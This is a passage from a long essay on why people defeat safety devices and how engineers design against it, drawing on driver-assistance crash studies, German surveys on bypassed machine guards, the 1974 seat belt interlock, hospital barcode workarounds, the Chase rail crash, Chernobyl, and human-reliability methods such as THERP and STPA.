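| PARTS | Lane departure warning and lane keeping | 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle leaves the road |
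| PARTS | The same, plus lane centering | 4% fewer such crashes |
| HLDI | Packages built around emergency braking, most with adaptive cruise control | 13% to 39% fewer claims for damage to other people's property |

All three studies record the equipment a car had or that was available on it, but not whether the driver was using it. The Texas study did not include lane centering, and neither did any Mazda package. PARTS did include it, but adding lane centering to the other lane systems made no clear difference to how often cars left the road.

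The Texas estimates come closest to showing whether drivers compensated. They include cars that never crashed, so they already count any crashes that happened because the systems made drivers less attentive. Accidents still fell, so drivers did not cancel the benefit. We can't calculate how much of it they offset, because the study doesn't estimate what the systems would have achieved if drivers had not changed their behavior.

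The estimated one-third reduction in fatal single-vehicle accidents is uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 14% to 46%. It is also larger than the reductions in the PARTS results, where the full set of lane systems cut fatal and serious road-departure crashes by 12%, and pedestrian braking cut fatal and serious crashes with people outside the car by 10%. If a trim received better headlights in the same year as driver assistance, the Texas method would include their benefit in its estimate of the assistance's effect. For fatal multi-vehicle accidents, the estimated effect is close to zero, with a margin of error from 22% fewer to 28% more.

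PARTS has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its estimates for emergency braking are very precise, but like NHTSA's studies of antilock brakes, they rely on comparison crashes that the system should not affect. If drivers with the system had 10% more crashes of every kind, the comparison crashes would rise too, and the estimated reduction would still be 49% when the true reduction would be 44%. Such an increase would cancel the benefit only if it nearly doubled these drivers' crashes, and the Texas data show no sign of an increase that large.

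HLDI measures claims per year of insurance, so its figures would also reflect a general rise in crashes. Basic emergency braking with a collision warning reduced claims for damage to others' property by 13%, and packages with newer braking systems reduced them by more. Mazda's Driver Attention Alert is designed to detect tired or inattentive drivers and prompt them to rest. Cars with the alert had 23% fewer property damage claims than unequipped cars, while cars with the rest of the package but not the alert had 30% fewer. HLDI suggests that the alert added no benefit because it works only after about 20 minutes of driving at between 41 and 86 mph.

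*AI at the Wheel* presents its results as early evidence for the benefits of vehicle automation and expresses hope for fully autonomous cars. The results are good evidence for systems that help an attentive driver at the moment he makes a mistake, but they are much less informative about systems that do most of the driving and depend on him to stay attentive.

### The missing evidence for partial automation

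Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, compared police-reported crash rates for BMWs and Nissan Rogues with and without partial automation, on the limited-access roads where people mostly use it. The BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower rates of lane departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone.

The Nissans with partial automation crashed less, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom have the system on. The difference therefore probably came at least partly from the people who bought these cars, or from something else about the cars, rather than from partial automation.

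Any benefit from partial automation is likely to be small. Interstates carry 26% of American traffic but have only 10% of the crashes, and emergency braking already prevents up to half of rear-end crashes. Many owners also leave partial automation off. People in group A of the Volvo study used it for only about 7% of their time on highways, so even if it had halved their risk whenever it was on, their total highway crashes would have fallen by less than 4%. A study of equipped cars could easily miss a change of this size, whether it was a decrease or an increase in crashes.

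As we saw with weak devices in general, a small benefit is also easy to cancel. In July 2024 Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents real-world crashes. She set out IIHS's position that people should regard it as a convenience feature until there is strong evidence otherwise, and that carmakers should build in robust safeguards against misuse. IIHS began rating those safeguards the same year. Her conclusion seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it does not mean that partial automation has been shown to cause crashes.

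Regulators have also treated the two kinds of system differently. The US government will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by fall 2029. Mueller and colleagues noted in 2024 that NHTSA's guidance on driver assistance displays and warnings was almost a decade out of date. From July 2026, the European Union's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires all new cars, with or without partial automation, to have a system that warns distracted drivers. These systems generally use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. Gaze is a better sign of attention than force on the steering wheel, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

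## Why operators disable interlocks, and what follows

Operators usually defeat an interlock because it stops them from doing part of their work. A machinist may need to watch a cutting tool that the guard hides, or reach a jam behind the guard. A faulty sensor may also stop a machine that is safe to run.

Suppose that a guard adds ten minutes to an operator's shift, and that without it he would suffer a serious injury once in 500 years of work on average. (Both numbers are invented.) Over 220 shifts a year, defeating the guard saves him about 37 hours. He should still leave it in place if he would give up more than about ten years' work to avoid the injury, as many people would to keep a hand. But he notices the 37 hours and cannot observe the risk. If he works without the guard for 40 years, he has a 92% chance of retiring unhurt, and each year without an injury will seem to confirm that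 he never needed it.

The gain and the harm may also go to different people. The employer gets the extra output, while the operator risks his hand. If he leaves the guard defeated at the end of his shift, the next operator faces the same risk and may not know about it.

### Guards on German machines

Accident statistics seldom record whether someone had defeated a guard. To find out how common this was in metalworking, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, ran two surveys for Germany's accident insurers. In the first, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other people from industry attending training courses. On average, they estimated that 37% of safeguards were defeated. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of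 machines*, divide this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily.

People often repeat the 37% as if somebody had counted the guards, but it is an average of opinions. The company safety specialists, who knew their own machines but may also have wanted to protect their employers, put the share at just under a third. A DGUV press release changed the unit as well, by reporting that "at least 37%" of *machines* were affected. (DGUV is the umbrella organization of the German accident insurers.)

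The second survey is better evidence about motives. Inspectors filled in a long questionnaire when they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, or when an employee pointed one out, and they asked the operators for their reasons. The 202 cases probably include too many that were easy to see and too few that involved software. According to the full DGUV report, 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.

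About a quarter of the operators said defeating the safeguard made the work faster or more productive. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing, clear faults more efficiently or set it up more quickly. In 9% of cases, the work required defeating the safeguard. Operators most often defeated safeguards to run the machine automatically or set it up, and 30 to 40% of these machines offered no safe way to do this with the safeguard working.

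Defeating a safeguard was also easy. It took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases required no special tool or key. In nearly 60% of cases the company tolerated it, and in 14% the operators said it was expected of them. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the means to defeat the safeguard along with the machine.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.2 and the operators at 2.5. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe. The report treats the inspectors' ratings as roughly correct and attributes the difference to the operators' experience that nothing usually happens. This explanation is plausible, but the inspectors' experience is unrepresentative too, because they hear about the accidents and not about the uneventful shifts. These 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, though the defeated safeguard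 did not cause all of them.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated that 27% of machines had safeguards that someone had defeated, including 10% where the defeat was permanent. For wood and metalworking, they estimated 40%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because the earlier question was about safeguards and this one was about machines. A machine with four guards counts as defeated even if an operator has defeated only one, so 40% of machines could mean far fewer than 37% of safeguards. Most respondents thought the problem had become less common over the previous ten years.

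They said that people most often defeat safeguards to find and clear faults (63%), to set up or adjust a machine (52%) and to repair it (51%). People often work close to the moving parts in these jobs. The earlier calculation, in which operators bypassed an interlock for a quarter of the working time and lost a quarter of its benefit, is therefore probably too optimistic for real machines.

Respondents whose managers tolerated the defeat of safety devices estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% among other respondents. They were also twice as likely to report an accident due to defeat (37% against 18%). Managers' attitudes may well make this much difference, but the same people answered all the questions, and some managers may tolerate defeat because they have bought machines that nobody can run with the devices working.

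### The car that would not start

*Buckling Up* (2004), a Transportation Research Board report on technologies for increasing seat belt use, recounts how American cars came to have seat belt interlocks. From 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers easily got around this by leaving the belt permanently fastened or pulled out. NHTSA preferred airbags or automatic belts, but when these were delayed, it required an interlock on every 1974 model. The engine would start only if the people in front sat down and then fastened their belts, in that order, which was meant to prevent both workarounds.

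Belt use more than doubled. Observers in six urban areas found that 59% of drivers wore belts in 1974 models, which had the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only the buzzer. A government study in 19 cities found 67% and 28%. An interlock that worked on everyone would have brought belt use to 100%, so this one achieved about half of the possible gain. The other half, its offset share, was lost because drivers defeated the interlock.

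Belt use then declined as more owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. Some of their complaints were reasonable. NHTSA kept a copy of an advertisement for Belt-Mate, a $4.98 device for overriding the interlock. According to the advertisement, a briefcase, a bowling ball or a bag of groceries on the front seat would stop the car from starting until the owner buckled it in. The seller had every reason to stress this problem, but the sensor's false alarms were a real fault.

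The law did little to stop people from defeating interlocks. In a February letter, NHTSA (1974) took the position that dealers could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale. But it later told a senator that it had no rules on disconnecting safety devices, only on installing them at the factory.

Before the rule, the agency had paid for a rental-car trial that gave some warning of what would happen. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and on about 50% with a reminder alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The trial could not show how many would do so, because people rarely tamper with a car they have rented for a few days.

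In October 1974, about 14 months after the interlock rule took effect, Congress abolished it. The new law, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), barred safety standards from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply, and did the same for buzzers lasting more than eight seconds. NHTSA then required a reminder of four to eight seconds. When researchers tested this on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. Owners who disconnected their interlocks lost only their own protection, but the drivers who complained to Congress ended the requirement for everyone and kept regulators from requiring a longer buzzer that might have worked better.

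Congress relaxed the ban on seat belt interlocks in 2012. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* now lets a standard allow an interlock but still not require one. By then people had been wearing belts for decades, and IIHS tested whether interlocks would now work better. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a trial of an interlock on the gearshift. Of 16 people who wore belts only some of the time, six got around the interlock at least once, for example by unbuckling during the trip. The researchers estimated that belt use would have risen by 24% if nobody had been able to get around it.

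The interlock also initially blocked all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to putting the car in gear before buckling up. A safety engineer who looks only at how many unbelted drivers an interlock stops will miss this inconvenience, which may determine whether the public accepts the device.

A later IIHS study, reported in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019), found that a persistent reminder worked as well as an interlock. David Kidd, who led the research, explained that many people forget their belts, and a reminder is enough for them. People who really dislike belts can find a way around the interlock. An interlock therefore adds little with either group, unless it is much harder to defeat than the ones studied.

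### Barcodes at the bedside

In many hospitals, a nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. The computer then checks that this patient should get this medicine, in this dose and form, at this time. In a 2008 paper, Ross Koppel and colleagues studied how staff used such systems in American hospitals. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for a later study, summarizes their main result as 15 types of workaround with 31 causes. In some cases, nurses attached copies of patients' barcodes to the computer cart. In others, they scanned medicines for several patients in advance and then carried them around together.

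Staff who use these workarounds still scan a barcode, but the scan loses most of its purpose. If Mrs. Jones's barcode is on the cart, the computer can confirm that a medicine is right for her, but not that she is the woman in the bed. The hospital's records will still show a successful check. This can be worse than switching the system off, because a manager who reads the records has no reason to suspect a problem, and other staff who believe the check was done may take less care.

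Koppel and colleagues found that wristbands got soaked or chewed, labels tore, batteries ran out, wireless connections failed and some medicines had no barcode. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, describes similar problems and reports that the extra steps slowed staff down, although barcodes were sometimes faster than paper. A nurse with an unreadable wristband and a patient in pain has to choose between following the procedure and giving the medicine on time, so it would be odd to call her reckless for skipping the scan.

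After many false alarms, staff also come to expect that the next alarm will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one dose in 500 is wrong and that one scan in 20 fails because of a bad label or a faulty scanner. Out of 10,000 doses, the system will correctly stop 20 and needlessly stop about 500. A nurse who assumes that an alarm is false will be right about 96% of the time. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medicines they recorded, but that figure doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes.

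### Drifting toward the boundary

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a 1997 paper by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describes what happens when many people in the same organization make their own choices about safeguards. Rasmussen pictured all the ways of doing a job as positions in a space with three boundaries. If the work crosses the first, the company goes out of business. If it crosses the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the limit of safe operation.

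Managers look for cheaper ways to work, which moves the organization away from financial failure, and workers look for easier ones, which moves them away from an unacceptable workload. Both changes tend to bring the work closer to the boundary of safe operation. Individual choices vary a lot from day to day, but pressure to reduce cost and effort pushes them in roughly the same direction, so the whole organization gradually drifts toward that boundary. Safety rules and campaigns counter the drift, and how close the work gets to the boundary depends on how strong they are.

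People have good information about two of the boundaries, since a company keeps accounts and workers know when they are tired. They know much less about the third. Rasmussen thought that multiple layers of protection make this worse. If a plant has several independent barriers, a worker who bypasses one will normally see no effect, because the others still hold. The danger he creates depends on what other people have done to those barriers, perhaps years earlier and in another department. An ordinary shortcut that had been harmless many times before may then lead to an accident.

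This model resembles Näätänen and Summala's account of a driver who takes a curve a little faster each time because the last time went well. It differs from Wilde's theory in that nobody is aiming for a particular level of risk. The German cases fit the model in at least one respect. When operators had defeated a safeguard for a special task, such as setting up, they left it defeated for normal production more than two thirds of the time, although they could usually have restored it quickly.

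Drift isn't inevitable, since most respondents to the same insurers' later survey thought that defeat had declined. Rasmussen could explain this by saying that the pressure for safety had grown, but he could equally explain any movement toward the boundary by saying that the pressures of cost and effort had grown. Unless somebody measures these pressures separately from the result, the model can't be tested, which is also the weakness of Wilde's target level of risk. The model's practical use is as a reason for investigators to look for the old, routine shortcuts behind an accident as well as the last mistake.

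### Three barriers and one person

The cost of a bypass depends heavily on whether it affects one barrier or several. Suppose that a plant has three barriers against some accident, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. (A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs its barriers, such as a rise in pressure.)

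Now suppose that one person bypasses two of the barriers together on 5% of these occasions, perhaps because both slow down the same task. On those occasions only the third barrier is left. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. The plant is 500 times more dangerous than its designers calculated, though all its barriers are in place 95% of the time. The table shows some variations.

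| Situation | All three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody bypasses anything | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People bypass two barriers on 5% of occasions each, independently | 1 in 28,000 |
| One person bypasses the same two barriers together on 5% of occasions | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, but those two barriers never fail when in use | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same as the third row, but the remaining barrier fails once in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
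| One person bypasses all three together on 5% of occasions | 1 in 20 |

Each of the two barriers is out of use as often in the second row as in the third, but the danger is 14 times greater when one person bypasses both at once. The fourth row shows that engineers would gain nothing by making the two bypassed barriers more reliable. They could instead improve the barrier that people leave alone, or make joint bypassing rarer. Joint bypassing would add no more than one in a million to the original risk only if it happened on no more than one occasion in 10,000.

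The people at the plant would have trouble noticing any of this. If a demand arises once a week and one in 2,000 demands leads to an accident, an accident will happen about once in 38 years, which is longer than most careers. The 5% is a share of demands, not of working time. If people bypass the barriers mainly when something has gone wrong with the machine, that share could be much higher than a survey of ordinary shifts would suggest.

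### The whistle at Chase

On January 4, 1987, three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and onto a track where an Amtrak passenger train was approaching at 120 to 125 mph. The crash killed the Amtrak engineer and 15 passengers and injured 174 other people. The official account is the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988).

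The Conrail crew should have had plenty of warning. A trackside signal almost two miles before the stop signal should have warned them to prepare to stop. A display in the cab repeated the signals and should have shown the most restrictive one starting 4,450 feet before the stop signal. A whistle was supposed to alert the engineer when the display changed to a more restrictive signal, and the brakeman riding with him was supposed to watch the signals and speak up. The train was moving at about 64 mph when the engineer finally braked, and at that speed it would cover 4,450 feet in 47 seconds.

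The Conrail engineer had no whistle to alert him because someone had muted it. Associated Press' *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987) reported that investigators found tape over its opening, and that according to some engineers, crews sometimes silenced the whistle because it was annoying. The Conrail engineer denied taping it. The whistle mostly duplicated the lights in the cab, so an alert crew would rarely need it on an ordinary trip.

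The crew had to test the cab signals before leaving but did not do so properly. Maintenance staff might have inspected the locomotive instead, but the one man on duty that morning had gone to refuel another locomotive elsewhere. The last recorded test of the cab signals on the crew's locomotive was 19 days earlier. The NTSB also concluded that marijuana had impaired both the engineer and the brakeman.

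The engineer, the brakeman and the whistle were meant to be three separate barriers. Marijuana impaired both men, who had also skipped the test that should have exposed the fault in the whistle. Multiplying the three failure rates as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of all three failing together.

The NTSB named two probable causes. The first was that the engineer, impaired by marijuana, failed to stop. The second was that neither Amtrak nor the federal regulator had required automatic backup devices on all trains on the line, and Conrail had not used them. Amtrak's own trains had equipment that applied the brakes if the engineer did not respond to a signal within six to eight seconds. The NTSB listed the muted whistle only as a contributing factor. That seems right, because the whistle could only alert an engineer who had already missed the signals, and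 we don't know whether he would have reacted in time. The Amtrak train was also going 20 mph over its speed limit, which made the crash more severe.

### Two accounts of Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is probably the most famous accident in which operators had switched off safety systems. They were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. For the test, they had disconnected the emergency core cooling system and blocked a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. The reactor's power had fallen much too low during the preparations, and they had pulled almost all the control rods out of the core to raise it.

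The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported on the accident later that year, relying on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. The group mentioned weaknesses in the reactor but attributed the accident mainly to the operators breaking many rules. In 1992, after Soviet investigators released much more information, the group published a revised report in which it changed its judgment of most of these violations.

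| What the operators did | Report of 1986 | Report of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the emergency cooling | A serious violation | Did not contribute to causing the accident |
| Blocked the shutdown signal from the turbines | A violation that removed an important protection | The rules allowed it |
| Ran the reactor at very low power | Against the rules | No rule prohibited it at the time |
| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but the rules did not make clear how dangerous it was |

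The revised report put much more weight on the design. In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam, especially at low power. A worse fault was that the emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. Each control rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully out. As the rod came down, the graphite replaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. Engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had properly explained it to the operators at Chernobyl. Pressing the shutdown button may well have set off the final surge in power.

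The advisory group did not clear the operators, who had brought the reactor into a condition that the test plan did not cover and had broken a real rule about control rods. But they had probably thought of it as a rule about controlling the reactor's power. Because of the reactor's design, breaking it also turned the shutdown system, their last barrier, into a hazard. The operators didn't know about that risk, so they could not have weighed it against the convenience of finishing the test.

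After an accident, disabled safety systems are easy to find and blame. To know whether disabling them mattered, investigators have to work out what would have happened if the operators had left them on. At Chernobyl, the emergency cooling system that operators had disabled would not have prevented the explosion, and they had not disabled the system that probably triggered it.

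## How engineers design for people who adapt

An engineer who expects operators to respond to a safeguard can choose one that depends less on their cooperation. Removing the hazard depends on it least, because operators then have nothing to defeat. After that come protecting people in ways they don't notice, removing their motive for defeating the safeguard, and making defeat difficult or conspicuous. Supervision and penalties come last, because they work only if people obey. (This order says nothing about how many injuries each method prevents. A seat belt needs the driver's cooperation on every trip and still saves many lives.)

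The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), its new law on machine safety, contains a shorter version of this order. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or reduce them by design, then add protection against those that remain, and finally tell users about any remaining risks.

### Methods that need little cooperation

At a junction with traffic lights, cars cross each other's paths at right angles, so people are safe only if drivers stop at red. A roundabout removes the crossing, and its curves force everyone to slow down. Persaud and colleagues (2001) studied 23 American intersections where engineers had replaced traffic lights or stop signs with roundabouts. They estimated that crashes fell by about 40% and injury crashes by about 80%. These figures come from real crashes, so they include the effect of any change in how people drove.

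A designer can often move a job away from a machine's moving parts. If the grease point is outside the guard, nobody has to open the guard to reach it. But a saw has to cut, so some of the hazard usually remains.

Protection that people don't notice is the next best choice, since they can't easily respond to it. Stability control, which a driver who never skids may not notice, is a successful example. However, manufacturers like to advertise safety equipment, so people may learn about it anyway. People are also unlikely to notice when this kind of protection stops working. The EU Regulation therefore requires that users be able to test a machine's safety functions where applicable, though this makes protection depend partly on their cooperation again. The Conrail crew at Chase had such a test for their cab signals and did not do it properly.

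### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

Some safeguards leave operators little choice but to defeat them. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012), a Canadian engineer, recalls at least two occasions when a client asked him to review a machine that its protective devices had made unusable. NHP Electrical's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014) lists more ordinary cases, such as guards that hide the work and procedures so slow that people ignore them.

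ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for machine guards, has gradually given more attention to why people defeat interlocks. The 2007 amendment noted that an alternative operating mode can prevent the temptation to do so. The 2013 edition added an evaluation of the motive, according to SICK, a maker of safety sensors. ISO published the third and current edition in September 2024, with a chapter on designing machines to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocks.

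Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a poster from another manufacturer, shows the procedure as a flow chart:

1. The designer applies the standard's basic rules for the interlock.
2. She checks whether anyone would have an incentive to defeat it. If not, she has finished.
3. If there is an incentive, she looks for a design change or another operating mode that would remove or reduce it.
4. If she can't find one, she adds measures against foreseeable defeat.

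An engineer looks for incentives to defeat a safeguard by listing the machine's operating modes and the tasks people do in each, then checking whether the safeguard allows each task. NHP Electrical describes this method from the Australian version of the standard. The engineer has to redesign any safeguard that prevents a task.

A hypothetical machine folds cardboard into boxes behind an interlocked guard. It jams 20 times a shift, and each restart after someone opens the guard takes 30 seconds.

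| Mode | Task | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from defeat | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Folding boxes | Yes | None | None |
| Automatic | Clearing jams | Yes, but slow | 10 minutes a shift | A faster restart |
| Setup | Adjusting the arms for a new box size | No, the operator must see them move up close | He can do the job | A safe setup mode |
| Fault-finding | Seeing why boxes jam | No, the guard hides the arms | He can find the fault | A window in the guard |
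| Cleaning | Wiping the arms | Yes, with the power off | None | None |

If an interlock lets the operator clear jams but makes him wait ten minutes a shift, the delay may be enough to make him tape down the switch. A designer who asked only whether each task was possible would miss this problem.

A setup mode has to protect people in some other way while the guard is open. Under the EU Regulation, selecting such a mode must do four things at once:

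- It disables all other operating modes.
- It allows dangerous movements only while the operator keeps holding a control.
- It allows them only under reduced risk, for example at low speed, and prevents hazards from linked sequences.
- It prevents anyone from setting off a dangerous movement by acting on a sensor.

If the designer can't meet all four conditions, she must provide other protection for the person inside.

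Industrial robots have long had a mode for technicians who have to stand near the arm with a handheld control while they teach it its movements. In this mode, the arm moves at no more than 250 mm a second, and it stops if the technician lets go of a switch on the control or squeezes it hard in fright. The low speed can create a new motive to bypass the limit, however, because the technician may want to watch the program at full speed before he leaves the enclosure.

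There is little direct evidence of how much such modes reduce defeat. Many of the machines in the German inspectors' survey offered no safe alternative to defeat, which suggests a better mode might help, but the inspectors did not survey a comparison group of machines with intact safeguards.

### Making defeat difficult or conspicuous

ISO addresses only reasonably foreseeable defeat, done by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape, wire, spare actuators and the ordinary tools needed to use the machine. The actuator is the part, usually on the guard, that operates the interlock's switch when the guard closes. It may be a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or an electronic tag. Designers probably do not have to prevent an electrician from rewiring the control cabinet.

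A loose magnet may be enough to defeat a simple magnetic switch. A coded switch responds only to a matching actuator. ISO calls the coding low-level for up to 9 variants, medium-level for 10 to 1,000, and high-level above that. With nine variants, an operator with a drawer of old actuators will probably find one that works. With thousands, he will almost certainly need the one on the guard, but he can still unscrew it and leave it in the switch. Coding is therefore much more useful if the designer also welds or glues the actuator in place.

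Engineers can also design a machine to detect that someone has defeated its guard. If an operator has to open a press to load each workpiece, the guard switch should change state every cycle, and the controller can stop the press when it doesn't. Someone who tapes down the switch then gets only one more workpiece out of the machine. This check is of little use for a guard that people open once a month.

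The American seat belt interlock of 1974 used the same principle by checking that the driver sat down before buckling up. It raised belt use but did nothing about the reasons people disliked belts, and many owners disconnected the whole system.

Similarly, if a designer makes the switch on a factory machine impossible to bypass but leaves the ten-minute delay, the operator may take off the guard. Designers therefore have good reason to deal with the motive first. SHP Online, a British trade publication, notes that ISO 14119 is meant both to make defeat less likely to succeed and to reduce the operator's incentive to try it.

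### Supervision and penalties

Enforcement can work well when the offence is easy to see. Police can see an unbelted driver from the roadside, and American seat belt laws raised belt use most where officers could stop drivers just for being unbelted. In football, referees watch every play, which probably helped the ban on ramming with the head succeed.

A supervisor may not see a spare actuator in a switch behind a panel, and the operator can remove it before an inspection. The supervisor may also like the extra output, and many of the German companies tolerated the defeat of safety devices. SHP Online reports that HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, often finds the practice recurring in the same organizations. Punishing one operator is unlikely to change much if the next one works on the same machine for the same supervisor.

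Machine-safety engineers therefore put rules, training and protective equipment last in their list of safety controls. Schrever, in *Workplace safety through machine design*, accepts that these controls are essential in many workplaces but warns that they rely entirely on people behaving predictably.

### What European law requires

The EU Regulation defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use in a way not intended in the instructions but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer must include such misuse in the risk assessment and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, so a line in the manual forbidding removal of the guard is not enough. Where appropriate, the instructions must also warn about misuse that experience has shown might occur.

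Guards must not be easy to bypass, but they must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. They must let people change tools and do maintenance, if possible without removing the guard. These requirements match several of the reasons German operators gave for defeating safeguards.

Machines must also record any intervention in their safety-related software. The record may expose someone who has changed the program, but not necessarily someone who has taped down a switch.

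The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed the date from the 14 January given in the Official Journal of June 2023. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organization, confirmed the later date in its August 2026 update, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Until the Regulation applies, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force, and it already defines foreseeable misuse in the same way. According to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, the law sets out the essential requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to European standards.

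### Putting the operator into the analysis

Engineers also use formal methods to predict what operators will do. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, treats human error much like the failure of a valve. Swain and Guttmann described it in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up each step's error probability in a table, adjusts it for stress, training and other factors, and combines the results.

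THERP also allows for errors that go together. If a second step would fail with probability N on its own, and the analyst judges that it depends highly on the first, its probability of failing after the first has failed is

(1 + N) / 2

Suppose that a technician has to reconnect the interlock on the box machine after a repair, and a colleague has to check it. The technician forgets once in 100 repairs, and the colleague misses the omission once in 100 checks. If their errors were independent, the machine would go back into service without its interlock after one repair in 10,000. But if the colleague mostly trusts the technician, THERP's formula raises his chance of missing the error to about 50%, so the machine would go back without its interlock after about one repair in 200. THERP works well for forgotten steps and checks of this kind.

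It works less well for deliberate defeat of safety devices. The handbook has entries for people who don't use a written procedure, so an analyst could also give bypassing a device a probability, but that probability depends on the design.

Suppose the operator forgets to stop the machine before reaching in for 3 of every 1,000 jams, and the interlock fails to stop it once in every 10,000 of those lapses. With 4,400 jams a year, he will reach into moving parts about once every 760 years if he never bypasses the interlock, and about once every 18 months if he bypasses it for 5% of jams.

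The engineer could add a second switch, so that both fail together only once in 100 million times, but restarting would then take a minute. Or she could keep the single switch and cut the restart to five seconds. Suppose operators would bypass the first design for 15% of jams and the second for 0.5%. The table shows the average time between occasions when the operator reaches into moving parts.

| Design | Nobody bypasses | Fixed 5% bypassing | Bypassing depends on the design |
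|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 760 years | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second switch, slow restart | 7.6 million years | 18 months | 6 months |
| Single switch, fast restart | 760 years | 18 months | 15 years |

An analysis that ignores bypassing strongly favors the second switch, which actually makes the machine three times as dangerous. With a fixed 5%, the two designs look equally good. Only the last column shows that the engineer should speed up the restart. (All these numbers are invented, and the three errors in 1,000 may change too. An operator who knows that the interlock is off may take more care, or he may stop bothering to switch off the machine.)

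The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a revised version of its method ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) in 2000. The analyst starts with a dangerous action and looks for circumstances in which it would seem right to the operator. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, operators cut back the emergency cooling because an instrument reading made them think the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water.

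On the box machine, the analyst might think of a worn guard switch that stops the machine even when the guard is closed. An operator with a truck waiting tapes it down, since he can see that the guard is closed. On the next shift, somebody opens the guard to clear a jam and the arms keep moving. The probability of the unsafe action is a sum over such contexts:

P(action) = Σ P(context) × P(action given context)

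If the switch malfunctions in 2% of shifts and operators tape it down in half of those shifts, this context alone contributes 1 percentage point to the probability that the switch is defeated in a given shift. Replacing worn switches sooner lowers this figure, so it depends on the design. But analysts can include only the contexts they think of, and the probabilities are largely expert judgment.

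Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats the operator as a controller who acts on a model of the machine and updates that model from what he sees and hears. For each command the operator can give, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

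Restarting the box machine is dangerous if someone has a hand inside. The operator may still restart it because the guard is closed on his side and he can't see a colleague at the back. STPA would also catch the taped switch, because the person on the next shift believes that opening the guard stops the arms. A light on the control panel that shows when an interlock is disabled would correct that belief. The method also covers managers, who control the operator through production targets.

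STPA does not produce probabilities, so it can't show which problem to fix first. An operator who understands the machine with complete accuracy may also still defeat the interlock to finish early, and the analyst will catch this only if she considers his goals as well as his beliefs about the machine.

In *A holistic assessment tool to estimate the probability of bypassing safeguards* (2019), the Quebec safety researchers Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah present a tool that roughly estimates how likely people are to bypass a safeguard, based on their incentives to do so. A company with little money can then start with the machines where bypassing is most likely. The researchers tested the tool on 18 machines in four plants and reported the results in *Testing and improving an ISO 14119-inspired tool to prevent bypassing safeguards* (2020). Users gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%,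 which shows that they found it practical but not that it predicts or reduces bypassing.

### Learning from devices in use

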